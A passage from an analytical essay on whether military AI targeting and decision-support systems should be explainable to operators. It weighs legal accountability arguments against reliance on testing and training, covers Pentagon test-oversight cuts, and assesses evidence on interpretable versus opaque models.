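That is an advantage, but the analogy also shows why machine learning is harder to explain. Engineers can explain GPS guidance in a sentence. To explain the truck classifier equally well, they would need a true account of which features raise the launcher score, which is hard to get. The ICRC accordingly lists weapons that incorporate machine learning among those likely to be too unpredictable, and so likely to fall under the ban it proposes. It is particularly concerned about weapons that go on learning after launch.

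*Algorithmic fog of war* argues that developers should analyse and alter algorithms during design and testing, because nobody can expect a commander to analyse one when lives are at stake or alter one in the field. Developers should then pass on the weaknesses they find as instructions on when not to use the weapon. The article's example is the Patriot air-defence system, which shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Investigators found that developers had paid too little attention to discovering the system's weaknesses, so its operators did not know about them. The example supports a duty to look for weaknesses and report them more than a duty to explain individual outputs, because good testing might have found the same faults.

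The ICRC also wants explainability at the legal review, so that the reviewer can anticipate how the weapon will operate. If learning later changes how the weapon selects or engages targets, the state must review it again.

### Who answers for the strike

Supporters also argue that people cannot fairly be held responsible for a decision if its grounds were hidden from them. On the panel that Woodcock describes, the Dutch researcher Jurriaan van Diggelen said that users who can't explain how a system arrived at its output are not properly engaged and may follow its advice blindly. The ICRC uses the term "human rubber stamp" for someone who attacks solely on a system's advice.

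*Algorithmic fog of war* presents a legal version of the argument that concerns impunity more than fairness to the officer. Criminal courts seldom punish people for results they could not foresee. The International Criminal Court generally requires that the accused knew a result "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Some legal systems require only that the accused saw a risk and accepted it. According to the article, even this lower standard is not met when the user knows nothing about how the system works.

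The article illustrates the problem of intent with a case from finance. In 2017 a US appeals court held that Coscia, a trader whose algorithm placed fake orders to manipulate prices, had the necessary intent. The court relied heavily on testimony that he had asked for software that would place such orders. If he had asked only for maximum profit and the algorithm had discovered fake orders by itself, a conviction would have been much harder. Intent could be similarly hard to prove for a commander who asks for more targets per day if the software meets that goal by lowering its standard for what counts as a launcher.

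Causation raises the same difficulty. When wind blows a missile into an apartment block, the person who fired it is still the legal cause if a reasonable person could have foreseen the result. With an opaque system, investigators may know only the result. The cause could be the user's settings, the surroundings, an enemy trick or a combination, and a court may hesitate to blame the user for any of these. The article concludes that opacity could protect users and designers by keeping them ignorant.

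That conclusion is too strong for most real cases, because few users are completely ignorant. An officer who has read in the test record that 16% of the objects the classifier scored near 0.9 were not launchers knows there is a risk. The record would help prove that the officer knew this under the lower standard, even without an explanation of the classifier's reasoning. Under the higher standard, even a good explanation would often not be enough for a conviction, since it would have to show that the officer knew this particular strike would go wrong.

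If commanders may rely on a system's stated limits, as Boothby argues in his Lieber Institute article, fault would lie largely with the reviewers and officials who set those limits. That is fairer to commanders, but it makes the review more important and does little to help prosecutors, who need a defendant with a guilty state of mind.

*Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI*, written to support a Canadian-led international working group, keeps more of the burden on commanders. It interprets their duty to "exercise appropriate care", a phrase from a political declaration on military AI, as a duty to make conscious decisions for the particular context. These decisions should draw on the system's function, the commanders' training on it and what they know about the target. Commanders can learn how the system functions and train on it before any attack, so this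 duty calls for general knowledge of the system more than an on-screen explanation.

### Examining a strike afterwards

*Algorithmic fog of war* argues that the Geneva Conventions also require states to investigate breaches, prevent their repetition and prosecute the gravest. If a system is opaque, investigators may be unable to determine what went wrong, especially if the weapon destroyed itself on impact. The same model may be running in hundreds of other weapons, so an unidentified fault can cause more deaths as soon as the next day.

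This argument supports traceability more clearly than a duty to explain. If the image and model are stored, analysts can rerun the model a month later with the tube masked or the wall removed from the image, so the explanation doesn't have to exist when the officer approves the strike. But they can't reconstruct from the model what else the officer checked, or why that seemed enough. A reason the officer wrote down at the time would often be more useful to a court than a saliency map.

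The ICRC asks for post-operation reviews of both the reliability of the software's output and how users responded to it. It also wants armed forces to have a way to suspend a system until it has been fixed and retested.

Article 36's *'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability* points out that civilian rules on automated decisions sometimes entitle the people harmed to an explanation. In war, these people would be survivors and the families of the dead. The 2025 Geneva clause required explanations only for those responsible for a weapon's use, and secrecy would make a wider duty very hard to obtain.

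### Informants, radar and analysts

The obvious objection to these arguments is that commanders already depend on sources they cannot inspect. An officer cannot directly examine the reasoning of an informant who reports a launcher in a yard, and few officers could explain a radar's signal processing. An experienced analyst may recognise a launcher instantly but struggle to say how. Kovite (2019), in *I, Black Box*, considers the demand for explainable AI alongside the limits of human deliberation. Boothby, in the Lieber Institute article, accepts that humans make mistakes too, and will probably make more as the pace of war increases.

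Supporters answer that an officer can question a human source, asking whether they saw the tube themselves, when, and whether it could have been a crane. An analyst can admit to being unsure, and a colleague who knows the district can object. For Boothby, the key difference is that others can identify a person's mistake, understand it and learn from it, while with AI this may be impossible or take too long.

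The argument that commanders can question their sources is convincing for an analyst in the next room. It is weaker for an informant who lies or has stopped answering the phone, and people often give mistaken accounts of their own reasoning. It doesn't apply to radar, which nobody can question. Commanders accept radar because engineers know the physics and can say when it will fail, for instance in heavy clutter or under jamming.

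People can find out how an analyst or a radar goes wrong. A fair standard would require the same of a classifier, though the person who finds out could be an engineer working months before the strike. Scale may justify requiring more, because a classifier that has learned to look for walls repeats the error in every district where it runs, while a confused analyst spoils a few reports. The ability to answer questions is not enough by itself, since a language model will answer any question fluently, whether or not its answers are true.

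### Where supporters part company

Supporters disagree about how much a user must understand. For decision-support systems, the ICRC wants interfaces that show users the causal link between inputs and outputs, how the algorithm works, how the system weights its data, and how current those data are. It also warns against overwhelming users with information. Article 36 would accept knowledge of the target profile and the effects. *Through a Glass, Darkly* asks whether a commander needs to understand how every node in a system connects, but does not say what level of understanding is required. It also cites scholars who think that much explainable-AI research offers only an "ersatz understanding", because it explains a simplified model instead of the real one.

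The sources also disagree about whether new law is necessary. *Algorithmic fog of war* considers a new treaty unlikely to come soon and finds existing law strong enough to rule out fully opaque weapons. The ICRC and Human Rights Watch want a treaty. Human Rights Watch also objects that the draft told states to preserve human control without banning weapons that inherently lack it. *Through a Glass, Darkly* recommends binding commitments alongside voluntary measures and information exchanges.

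The widest gap concerns decision-support systems. Human Rights Watch and Article 36 make their demands about autonomous weapons. The ICRC's position paper expressly leaves out decision-support systems, and *Algorithmic fog of war* mainly concerns physical weapons. In its submission to the Secretary-General, the ICRC asks for a binding ban on autonomous weapons that users cannot understand, predict or explain, but offers only "preliminary recommendations" on explaining decision-support systems. Yet the explanations it recommends for those systems are more detailed than those the ban would require.

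The reason for the difference is that an officer using decision support is still there to cross-check. Davison told Woodcock's panel that users give up some control to an autonomous weapon, whereas with decision support the task is to preserve human judgement. But on the same panel, the legal researcher Klaudia Klonowska doubted that anyone can separate the human's influence on such a decision from the machine's. If she is right, the distinction relies too heavily on the officer's presence as a safeguard.

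Other supporters want the debate to give more attention to decision-support systems. Dorsey, Bo and colleagues, four scholars who made their own submission to the Secretary-General, observe that discussion of AI in warfare has centred on autonomous weapons for a decade. The Asser Institute's *Experts urge immediate safeguards on military use of AI Decision-Support systems* reports that they ask states to reassert human legal reasoning and to recognise the subtle ways decision-support systems influence it. Project Ploughshares' *Submission to the UNSG on Artificial intelligence in the military domain* lists decision support for the use of force first among its pressing areas.

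The verification argument supports including decision-support systems, because it concerns an officer who is using one and must decide whether the evidence on a particular target is good enough.

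## The case for relying on testing, training and teamwork instead

Critics of an explainability standard reply that soldiers have always relied on equipment they could not explain, and could do so safely when others had tested it thoroughly and trained them to use it. Wood argues this at length. He considers research on explanations valuable in designing military AI, but he objects to making explainability a basic requirement for responsible use in combat, where he thinks it does little good and might do harm.

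### Who would read the explanation

Wood first sets aside the many autonomous weapons that contain no AI. Their crews need to know only when the weapons will work and when they won't. Crews learn this in training, and they don't have to be engineers to see that a situation is likely to cause an accident.

He adds that much of the AI in military service is simple enough to follow, and that opacity, where it exists, is often harmless. He cites the AI pilots that outperformed humans in several respects in DARPA's dogfighting trials. Nobody can fully explain their manoeuvres, but he reasons that attacking the wrong target is much less likely in a fight between jets.

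This part of the argument has become weaker over time. It may still hold for most weapons, but it does not hold for Maven, which uses image classifiers and language models. Wood and colleagues, writing in 2026, themselves describe deep-learning models that identify soldiers and tanks in live sensor feeds. They recommend judging each type of system separately instead of debating "AI" in general, which would be compatible with requiring explainability for some systems and not others.

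For systems that really are opaque, Wood says explanations would be useful to engineers. Knowing why a classifier flagged a truck helps them correct its training or find the fault after an accident. But nobody reads an autonomous weapon's explanations during a mission, so he thinks they have no value then. Commanders could not usefully read them beforehand either, because they don't know what angles, temperatures and light the weapon will encounter. A list of every possibility would be too long to use, and a shortened list might omit the one that mattered.

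That reasoning works against explanations of single outputs, but it is much weaker against global explanations, such as a warning before launch that a weapon will strike anything with the outline of a truck.

Wood argues that when a person supervises the system and can stop it, an explanation short enough to read in combat will leave out subtle factors behind the output, possibly including the feature that the software got wrong. A full explanation would take too long to read and might require training in computer science. This problem matters less at a headquarters that spends days on a target list, where officers could read several pages about a single truck.

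Explanations could also make a system look easier to operate than it is. Commanders might assume that anyone trained on one explainable system can switch to another, a belief Wood calls "one training fits all". They might let poorly trained people operate a system because they think reading its explanations carefully is enough. Officials might treat explainability as a formality, then field a system that nobody knows well enough to operate. Wood offers no measurements of these risks, although experiments on over-reliance are relevant to some of them.

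### Dogs and their handlers

Wood wants people to train with machines for a long time, as handlers do with combat dogs, rather than rely on explanations. No one can read a dog's reasons, but its handler can usually predict what it will do, including when it will misbehave, and can keep it out of situations where it is unreliable. An animal psychologist might know more about why dogs act as they do but predict this dog's behavior less well. Wood thinks it is reasonable to hold the handler responsible for the dog's mistakes.

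Wood illustrates the point with his own dog, Buddy, whose sniffing he sorts into at least six types. Buddy sniffs a little faster and more frantically when he has found the scent of food and is trying to get to it first. Wood then has to leash him at once, because some human food can kill a dog. This description wouldn't help a stranger much, who doesn't know how fast Buddy normally sniffs.

In Wood's example of bad teamwork, the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for an Iranian F-14 fighter in 1988 and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. Wood blames overconfidence in the ship's Aegis combat system, a poor interface and failures of cooperation between units, and argues that better communication would have prevented the disaster. The case supports his claim that a system can be explainable in principle and still contribute to a catastrophe. It is weaker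 evidence that explanations don't matter to operators, because a poor interface is partly a failure to give the crew information they needed.

The comparison with dogs is convincing about prediction, but users of targeting software may not get the kind of experience that dog handlers do. A handler watches the dog every day and sees immediately whether a prediction was right. An officer who approves a strike on a distant truck may never learn whether it was a launcher, and years of such work could build confidence without skill. Software also changes faster than a dog does. When a supplier replaces the model, the officer is in effect working with a different system under the same name, and the Pentagon now aims to deploy new models within 30 days of release. Wood proposes dedicated handlers for individual systems or small groups of them, but this is hard to imagine for software with as many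 users as Maven.

*Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024), a paper on military decision-support systems, proposes a more workable scheme for large systems. Commanders would qualify each operator, then certify that the whole unit can carry out its commander's intent with the software. They would repeat the certification often because conditions keep changing. Units would log how the software performed, and an AI safety officer would record incidents and report them to developers and other users. These logs could supply some of the feedback that a dog handler gets automatically.

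### Drugs that nobody could explain

The philosopher Alex London made a similar argument about medicine in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and after half a century of use nobody is certain how lithium steadies mood. Doctors prescribed both drugs because experience showed that patients benefited.

Plausible explanations have misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that this was false. Many people also expected high doses of vitamins to prevent disease, but in one trial of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, people at high risk of lung cancer who took the supplements had higher rates of cancer and death than those who did not.

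London concludes that where people understand causes poorly, careful evidence that something works matters more than an explanation of why it should. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice". If an opaque program diagnoses a disease more accurately than a readable one, a hospital that insists on the readable one will miss cases it could have caught.

He would permit this only under strict conditions. Regulators would limit each program to tasks on which trials had confirmed its accuracy, much as they approve a drug for particular illnesses. Developers would look for conditions that make the program inaccurate. Before hospitals adopted it, researchers would run trials comparing patient outcomes with those under existing practice, and the checks would continue afterwards. A comparable approval for the truck classifier might cover one type of launcher in desert images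 from one satellite, and exclude snowy scenes.

Whether medical AI must be explainable is still debated. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a 2025 review of arguments on both sides, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. An equivalent military rule would be stricter for autonomous weapons than for software that advises an officer.

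London's conditions are harder to meet in war than in a hospital. Researchers can follow patients for years and count how many recover, but armies can't run a controlled trial of a targeting system in the war they are about to fight. An enemy, unlike a tumour, can also change its appearance in response to new software.

### What a 99% test score is worth

Even a sound test result is easy to misread when the target is rare. Suppose one vehicle in 1,000 in a district is a missile launcher, and a classifier is right 99% of the time on launchers and ordinary vehicles alike. Among 100,000 vehicles it would flag 99 of the 100 launchers and 999 ordinary vehicles, so about 9% of its alarms would be correct:

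$$\frac{0.99 \times 0.001}{0.99 \times 0.001 + 0.01 \times 0.999} \approx 0.09$$

On a test set with equal numbers of launchers and ordinary vehicles, 99% of the same classifier's alarms would be correct. Overall accuracy can mislead even more, because a program that labelled every vehicle ordinary would be right 99.9% of the time in this district but would never find a launcher.

For nine alarms in ten to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one ordinary vehicle in 9,000. To show this with 95% confidence, testers would have to run it on roughly 27,000 ordinary vehicles without a false alarm, which is feasible because ordinary vehicles are easy to photograph. To confirm a detection rate of at least 99% with the same confidence, they would have to run it on about 300 launchers without a miss, and launchers are not easy to photograph. Three hundred pictures of the same four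 launchers would be much weaker evidence, because the results would not be independent.

Adding a second check can help more than greatly improving the classifier. If a drone crew checked every flagged vehicle with the same 99% accuracy, and its mistakes were unrelated to the classifier's, about 91% of the vehicles that both identified as launchers would actually be launchers. That figure depends on the mistakes being unrelated, which is hard to establish without some idea of what the classifier relies on.

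### Enemies who change the conditions

The main reply to Wood and London is that a test supports trust in a system only when the conditions of use resemble those of the test. Probasco and colleagues point out that models which had predicted shopping, traffic and supply chains well began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. They also warn that a model trained to find flooded buildings in overhead images of Houston would not necessarily work in Russia or Germany, where the landscape differs.

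In war, the enemy causes some of these changes deliberately. Probasco and colleagues point out that enemies try to conceal their most valuable capabilities, which are often rare to begin with, so developers have few examples for training or testing. Some enemies are also skilled at active deception.

A classifier that had learned to look for walled yards would fail as soon as the enemy moved its launchers into orchards and parked fuel tankers behind the walls. Its old test score would no longer show how accurate it was, and the officer could not tell this from the score. A faithful explanation could have helped much earlier, because testers who knew that the classifier relied on walls would have tested it on launchers in other places.

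Wood could accept this, since he wants engineers to have explanations. So both sides can support explanations for developers and testers, and they differ mainly over whether operators must have them too.

Defenders of testing can also answer that units would notice a change in conditions, even without explanations, if they kept comparing a sample of outputs with later intelligence. They probably would, but only if someone did the comparing, and only after some strikes had gone ahead on bad outputs. Wood himself assumes that governments act in good faith, that developers look for problems as hard as they can, and that they set systems to avoid false alarms even if this means missing targets. He also sets aside systems that keep learning in the field.

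### Whether the testing exists

In the United States, an office under the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation independently checks weapons testing. Congress created it in 1983 after scandals over weapons that failed in use or in trials. The armed services run the tests, while the office oversees them and reports to the defence secretary and Congress.

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its civilian posts from 126 to 30. It had filled only 106 of them at the time, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reported that a stopgap budget law paused layoffs across the government that November, and staffing partly recovered. By January 2026 the office had 45 authorised civilian posts, according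 to the staffing table in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress.

GAO found that the changes streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee tests. Staff said that they now had to cover more programmes, or programmes in unfamiliar fields, and that this raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented faults. A halt to a support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months. The oversight list fell from 265 programmes in 2024 to 173 in 2025, partly because some programmes were cancelled or merged.

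Hegseth justified the cuts as removing redundant work and projected savings of $300 million a year. Former officials quoted in Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025) thought the office's second opinions might get worse but safety might not suffer. They may be right, because the services still run their own tests. But a second opinion matters most when the testers have an interest in the result, as a service does when it wants the weapon it is testing.

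Outsiders can now check less for themselves. By 31 July 2026 the office had taken all its unclassified annual reports off its website, according to a letter published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026). The letter adds that in February the oversight list included only 15 of about 110 programmes on a fast-track route for new weapons. Some of the office's staff told GAO they feared the services could use this route to avoid certain tests. Congress has since required the defence secretary to request enough money for the office to do its job, but the letter contends that this is not happening.

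Those findings concern weapons in general, but the evidence on AI is similar. The Pentagon reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an audit published in October. In the same month, the Pentagon division in charge of responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts, and 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's plan were still incomplete in April, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI system each. In three cases, respondents were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the outputs, according to *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (EconoTimes, 2026). Ten cases are too few to generalise from, but without such monitoring nobody would notice a change like the launchers' move to the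 orchards.

Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, welcome the removal of barriers to military AI but argue that the capacity to evaluate it has not kept pace. In May 2026 the Pentagon raised the number of AI suppliers cleared for its most classified networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in evaluation infrastructure, staff or legal capacity. A presidential memorandum in June called for AI to be reliable and controllable, but it named no office to ensure this and directed no funding to it. They add that hurried evaluation defeats its own purpose, because operators learn to distrust a model whose failures nobody has identified, and then work around it.

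By late November it was unclear who was in charge of Maven. Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm the name of its programme director to Vincent (2026, *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*). The department had already renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office and removed most of the office's senior positions from its website.

This is a serious problem for relying on testing instead of explanations, but it doesn't by itself favour an explainability standard. Testers would need much the same staff, data and access to the model to judge whether an explanation was faithful, so an armed force that cannot properly test its truck classifier is unlikely to be able to check the classifier's explanations either.

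## The case for readable models, and whether they cost performance

Armed forces would have fewer explanations to check if they used models that people could read directly. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. She writes mostly about courts and hospitals, but her reasons apply to targeting too. The usual objection is that readable models are less accurate, and Rudin calls it a myth that they have to be. The evidence mostly supports her for tabular data with well-chosen features, but it is thin for images and contradicts her for language.

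### Why an explanation of an opaque model must be wrong somewhere

Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a second, simpler model that imitates the opaque one. If the imitation were perfect, nobody would need the original, so the two must differ for some inputs. An explanation model that agrees with the classifier 90% of the time is wrong about one output in ten, and the officer looking at the truck cannot tell whether this output is one of them. Sheh and Monteath add that, in general, the only way to find out where the two models differ, and by how much, is to try more inputs.

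A simple model that always gives the same answer as the model it imitates can still base that answer on different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica built a simple model of the scores that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin thinks COMPAS may instead use only factors correlated with race, such as age and criminal history. Similarly, a simple model could reproduce the truck classifier's scores from the length of the tube while the classifier relied on the walls, if the two were correlated in the pictures.

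The argument is strongest against explanations that try to stand in for the whole model. A narrower explanation, such as "With the tube masked out, the score drops to 0.3", is the result of an experiment on the classifier and can be true. Rudin objects that narrower explanations like this one leave out too much. She shows two saliency maps of the same photograph, one for why it might contain a Siberian husky and one for a transverse flute, and they look almost identical. So "must be wrong" is better read as "must be wrong or incomplete". An incomplete explanation can still be useful, as Rudin seems to accept elsewhere. She describes a network that judged chest x-rays partly by the word "portable", which indicated the type of x-ray machine, and writes that an interpretable model "or even an explainable model" would have exposed the problem.

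Her more practical argument is that a readable model makes it easier to account for information the model doesn't have. Suppose the officer knows that a water company stores pipes in the yard. The officer can't tell from a score of 0.9 how much to subtract for that. If the score came from a points table, the officer could see that the tube supplied four of the seven points, and that those four were now in doubt.

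### How readable models work

The launcher points table is an example of a scoring rule. People wrote such rules by hand long before machine learning. One from 1928, for predicting parole violations, gave points for being a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant", so being readable doesn't make a rule good, though it does make a bad one easy to spot. Today an algorithm can choose the features and the points. Rudin describes the general task as finding the model $f$ that minimises

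$$\frac{\text{number of training examples } f \text{ gets wrong}}{\text{number of training examples}} + \lambda \times \text{size}(f)$$

where the size is the number of rules or terms. If $\lambda$ is 0.01, the algorithm adds another term only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. Problems of this kind are hard to solve, because the number of possible tables is enormous, but specialised algorithms now manage it in minutes for a moderate number of features.

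The same method can produce if-then rules. One of Rudin's models predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, or is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three priors, and otherwise predicts none. On data from Broward County, Florida, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1% of those inputs, about 73% of the forms will contain a mistake. However, COMPAS is opaque because its owner keeps it secret. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin suspects it would be interpretable if published, so the comparison doesn't show whether readable models can match neural networks.

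An additive model replaces fixed points with curves. For the truck it might compute

$$z = b + f_1(\text{vehicle length}) + f_2(\text{tube length}) + f_3(\text{distance to the nearest road})$$

and convert $z$ into a score with the same formula as the classifier. Each $f$ is a curve that people can print and look at. The tube curve might be flat up to six metres, climb steeply to ten and then level off. An expert who saw it climbing again at 25 metres, where no launcher exists, would know that something had gone wrong in training. The limitation is that each feature contributes the same amount whatever the others are. If a long tube is suspicious on an eight-wheeled truck but normal on a pipe trailer, a purely additive model cannot express it. Newer versions add a few curves for pairs of features, at some cost in readability.

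Models built from points or curves need features that somebody has already measured, but a photograph supplies only pixels. Prototype networks, which Rudin's group helped to develop, compare parts of pictures instead. During training, the network picks out typical patches from the training images, such as the head of a particular species of sparrow. Given a new picture, it looks for patches that resemble the stored ones and adds up the weighted similarities. The explanation, that part of the picture looks like part of a known launcher, is therefore part of the calculation. If the stored "launcher" patches were pieces of wall, a tester would see this before the system reached a unit.

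A concept-bottleneck model bases its answer on named concepts rather than the image patches used by a prototype network. A first network converts the image into concepts that people have chosen and labelled, and a simple second model computes the answer from those concepts alone. For the truck, the first network might output eight wheels (0.95), a tube longer than eight metres (0.90) and an earth bank (0.20). Anything above 0.5 counts as present, so the points table gives three points for the wheels and four for the tube, enough for an alert. The officer zooms in, sees that the tube is the boom of a crane, and switches that concept off. The total falls to three and the alert disappears, a correction the officer could not make with a heat map.

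The first stage is still opaque, though. It may have learned to report "tube" whenever it sees a walled yard, in which case the label describes what the developers wanted it to detect, not what it detects. But the design lets a person check the label against the picture, which isn't possible with the few hundred unnamed numbers near the end of an ordinary network.

Even a simple model can be misread. *No silver bullet*, a reply to the enthusiasm for interpretable models, points out that explanations people read off them by hand can contain any number of redundant features. For example, a truck with the wheels, the tube and the bank scores nine, and an officer might report the bank as a reason for the alert, although the wheels and tube were enough. For decision trees and rule lists, a program can quickly work out which features were needed, so this is more a reason to supply such a program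 than to avoid the models.

Secrecy is a harder problem in war than in Rudin's examples. In reply to the worry that people will game a published model, she argues that a well-designed one should reward real improvement, so that anyone who raises their credit score has become more creditworthy. But an enemy who captured the points table would cover the tube with a tarpaulin. Opaque classifiers can be fooled too, but an enemy who reads a short table learns exactly what to hide.

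### DARPA's chart and what its programme found

Much of the belief in a trade-off between performance and explainability goes back to a chart in DARPA's August 2016 call for proposals on explainable AI. The chart plotted performance against explainability, showing deep learning as the most accurate and least explainable method and decision trees as the reverse. Rudin objects that the chart was not based on data and that its axes have no units. She also asks whether anyone would think it fair to compare a 1984 decision-tree algorithm with a 2018 deep network.

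In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha call the chart of performance against explainability "notional", and write only that there "seems to be" an inherent tension between the two. But the programme was built around that assumption. It funded three strategies: changing deep networks so that they learn more explainable features, making readable models more accurate, and inferring an approximate explanation by experimenting on a model as a black box. Eleven teams started in May 2017. A twelfth studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory was the evaluator.

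Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021) reported evidence in *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* that explainability can improve performance. They suggest this is because training a system to produce explanations gives it extra guidance about what matters, though this may not hold in every case. *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of slides by the programme manager, Turek, gives one example. A technique called Guided Zoom checks whether the evidence a network used for its answer resembles the evidence it used in training, and corrects the answer if not. It raised accuracy from 82.3% to 85.0% on bird species, from 86.9% to 88.3% on dog breeds and from 87.5% to 88.9% on types of aircraft.

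These are real gains, and telling similar aircraft apart is close to a military task. The result shows that tools made for explanation can improve accuracy, but not that a readable model can match an opaque one, because the underlying network was as opaque as before.

The programme could have tested that second claim but mostly didn't. The original plan was to measure every team on one of two common problems. The organisers decided they would learn more from a variety of problems. That was probably right for inventing techniques, but it meant there were no head-to-head results from which to redraw the chart. Turek's slides, from near the end of the programme, still label the chart "notional".

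Some other findings were discouraging. The psychology team was supposed to turn theories of explanation into a computational model, but Gunning and colleagues say this proved "a bridge too far". One of the development teams reported in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, And Bad Mental Models* that many agents trained by trial and error performed well but were extremely brittle and could not usefully be explained. This suggests that if an agent's success rests on a jumble of accidental tricks, no explanation method could give a short, true account of its strategy.

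The teams also ran user studies with about 12,700 participants, 10,800 of them unsupervised. According to Turek, people preferred systems that provided explanations, and explanations helped more when the AI was wrong, but the effort of interpreting them could make users perform worse. In one study, radiologists who saw examples chosen to illustrate a model's behaviour could predict the model's output better than they could predict the medical condition.

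### Tables of chosen features

Rudin's claim is easiest to test on tables, where each row is a case and each column is a meaningful measurement. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine-learning models on 20 tables. They tuned all of them, in 68,500 runs, and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

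Older results also suggest that readable models can perform as well as black boxes. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition that asked entrants to build a black box that predicted defaults and then explain it. Rudin reports that interpretable models did just as well on the data, and her own group's additive model won a prize. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Because the team could read the results, it found mistakes in the data and false assumptions about it, and fixing those improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm would have. Data about targets is at least as messy as the grid's cable records from the 1890s, so this may be her most relevant example.

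*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites a finding by the statistician David Hand that simple models often reach more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. This frequently cited figure is compatible with a large difference in errors. If predictive power means improvement over guessing, consider a task where guessing is right 50% of the time and a complex model is right 95% of the time. A simple model with 90% of that improvement would be right 90.5% of the time and make nearly twice as many errors as the complex one.

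Readable models can perform measurably worse, but the gains from added complexity can level off early. *Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2023) searched for models that predict high-ozone days from 72 measurements. It scored each model by the probability that the model ranks a random high-ozone day above a random ordinary one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A model using a single measurement scored 0.802, and one using five, with no interactions between them, scored 0.878. The best model from the search came close to the score of a model optimised for accuracy alone.

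The strongest evidence on the other side comes from a newer kind of opaque model. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, set up a public leaderboard on 51 tables, chosen by hand from 1,053. Its 16 initial models included one modern additive model, the explainable boosting machine. The leaderboard uses Elo ratings, as chess does, in which a 400-point lead means an expected ten wins for every loss. In *TabPFN-3* (2026), the developers of a large pretrained network for tables report that their best version leads every model outside its own family by more than 200 points. By the Elo formula,

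$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-200/400}} \approx 0.76$$

so the network should beat its nearest outside rival on about three tables in four.

That is a clear lead, and it is evidence against the claim that opacity never helps on tables. But Elo counts how often a model wins and ignores by how much. A model that was better by a tenth of a percentage point on every table would have a very high rating and no practical advantage. This is how Kruschel and colleagues can find no strict trade-off even though opaque models lead the rankings. A decision about the truck depends on the size of the performance gap rather than the rating.

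TabArena also leaves out the conditions that matter most to an army. Its first version covers only data in which test cases resemble training cases, and it excludes tables with fewer than 500 training examples. An army may have few examples of launchers because they are rare, and new cases may not resemble old ones because the enemy moves them. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 16 interpretable methods on 216 tables and included tests under distribution shift, but compared the methods only with one another. Explainable boosting machines and a method that searches for short formulas were usually best at predicting a number. No method was reliably ahead at choosing between two categories, such as launcher and tanker, and the characteristics of a table didn't help to predict which would do best, so a developer would have to try several. Billa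 and colleagues also found that the methods that do most to keep a model small take much longer to train, which they call an "interpretability tax". The extra time would not be a problem for an army training on a table of a few thousand vehicles.

Readable models do fall short on some tabular datasets. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models perform worse when the answer depends on many features acting together, though they stay competitive on tabular data generally and on small datasets in particular. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* goes further, claiming that many interesting real problems cannot be modelled adequately with readable methods. It cites an argument about medicine similar to London's.

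In a targeting system, the program that ranks candidates is the most natural place for a readable model, because its inputs, such as target values and available munitions, already form a table. Rudin proposes a rule that would fit here, banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would only require the supplier to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives were.

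### Why many models can be nearly equal

Rudin's explanation for these results is an argument about how little a limited set of data can settle. Take all the models of some kind whose error is within a small margin of the best one:

$$R(\varepsilon) = \{\, f : \text{error}(f) \le \text{error}(f_{\text{best}}) + \varepsilon \,\}$$

She calls this the Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains a simple model that is both accurate and readable.

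The set of models with similar accuracy tends to be large when the data leave a lot of uncertainty. With 300 test pictures, a measured accuracy of 95% has a margin of error of about 2.5 points, so a model that scored 93% might be just as good. Overlapping features also enlarge the set. If launchers are long, heavy and eight-wheeled, a model can use any of the three features and do about equally well. Noise can have the same effect, because when the outcome is partly luck, as with future arrests, a more complex model can't predict that part any better. The set is therefore likely to include a readable model when the features already mean something, there aren't many of them, and different algorithms get similar scores. A developer can test the last condition in an afternoon.

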